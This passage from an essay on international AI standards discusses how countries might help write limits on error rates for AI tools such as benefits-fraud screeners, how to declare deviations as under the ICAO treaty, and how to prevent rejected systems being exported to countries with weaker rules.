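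Giving more countries a say in writing the standard would help. The group that ICAO set up in 2026 to advise on its audits includes experts from Senegal, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and the eastern Caribbean as well as the US and Britain. But a third of ICAO's members struggle to keep their own aviation laws up to date, so many would have few people to spare for drafting international ones. An AI standards body could pay for such countries' travel and technical advisers.

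Countries can also openly declare which parts of a standard they don't follow. Under the 1944 treaty that created the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a government that can't or won't follow an ICAO standard is supposed to notify the organization of the difference, so that other governments know about it. An AI standard could work the same way. The notices would also show which rules have little support, which a unanimous committee vote may hide.

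Neither remedy makes the requirement neutral, because any limit on how many honest applicants a tool may flag is a decision about how much delay honest people should put up with to catch cheats. Experts can estimate the consequences of limits of 2% and 5%, but they have no special authority to choose between them. Countries with different values may reasonably want different limits, even if they all helped write the standard.

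### Weaker requirements abroad

But letting countries choose their own limits could send unsafe systems to the people with the least protection. If Halvia allows a benefits tool to flag 2% of honest applicants and Corvenia allows 10%, the company can sell Corvenia the tool that Halvia rejected. Corvenians are also less able to appeal its mistakes. The EU's AI Act doesn't prevent this, because it covers systems sold or used in the EU and doesn't forbid companies to export those they couldn't sell at home. This objection applies mainly to separate national standards, because they vary the requirement itself. Varying the checks doesn't raise the same problem if regulators check enough to be equally sure of the result in each country.

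The best argument for allowing some variation is that the same limit can be right in one country and harmful in another. In 1999 the manufacturer of the first rotavirus vaccine withdrew it in the US because it caused a rare but serious bowel obstruction in infants. Few American children died of rotavirus, so withdrawal made sense there. In poor countries the virus killed several hundred thousand children a year, and the vaccine would probably have prevented far more deaths than it caused. But governments there were reluctant to use a vaccine that Americans had rejected, and children waited years for a replacement. Similarly, a medical chatbot that makes too many mistakes to be used in Oslo might do more good than harm in a district without a doctor.

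This argument works only if the people who bear the risk also get the benefit. A mother in a poor country could have gained a lot from the vaccine. An honest Corvenian applicant gains little from a benefits tool with a looser limit. The ministry that chose the limit saves money whenever a payment is late, so its consent is a poor substitute for the applicants' consent.

A standard could therefore let countries change a limit only if they publish their reasons and an estimate of who gains and who loses. It could also borrow from medicine, where an importing country can ask the exporting country's regulator for a certificate stating whether a drug is approved there and, if not, why. Under a similar rule for AI, the Corvenian ministry could not buy the tool until the company disclosed that Halvia had rejected it. Corvenian reporters could then ask the minister why she wanted it.
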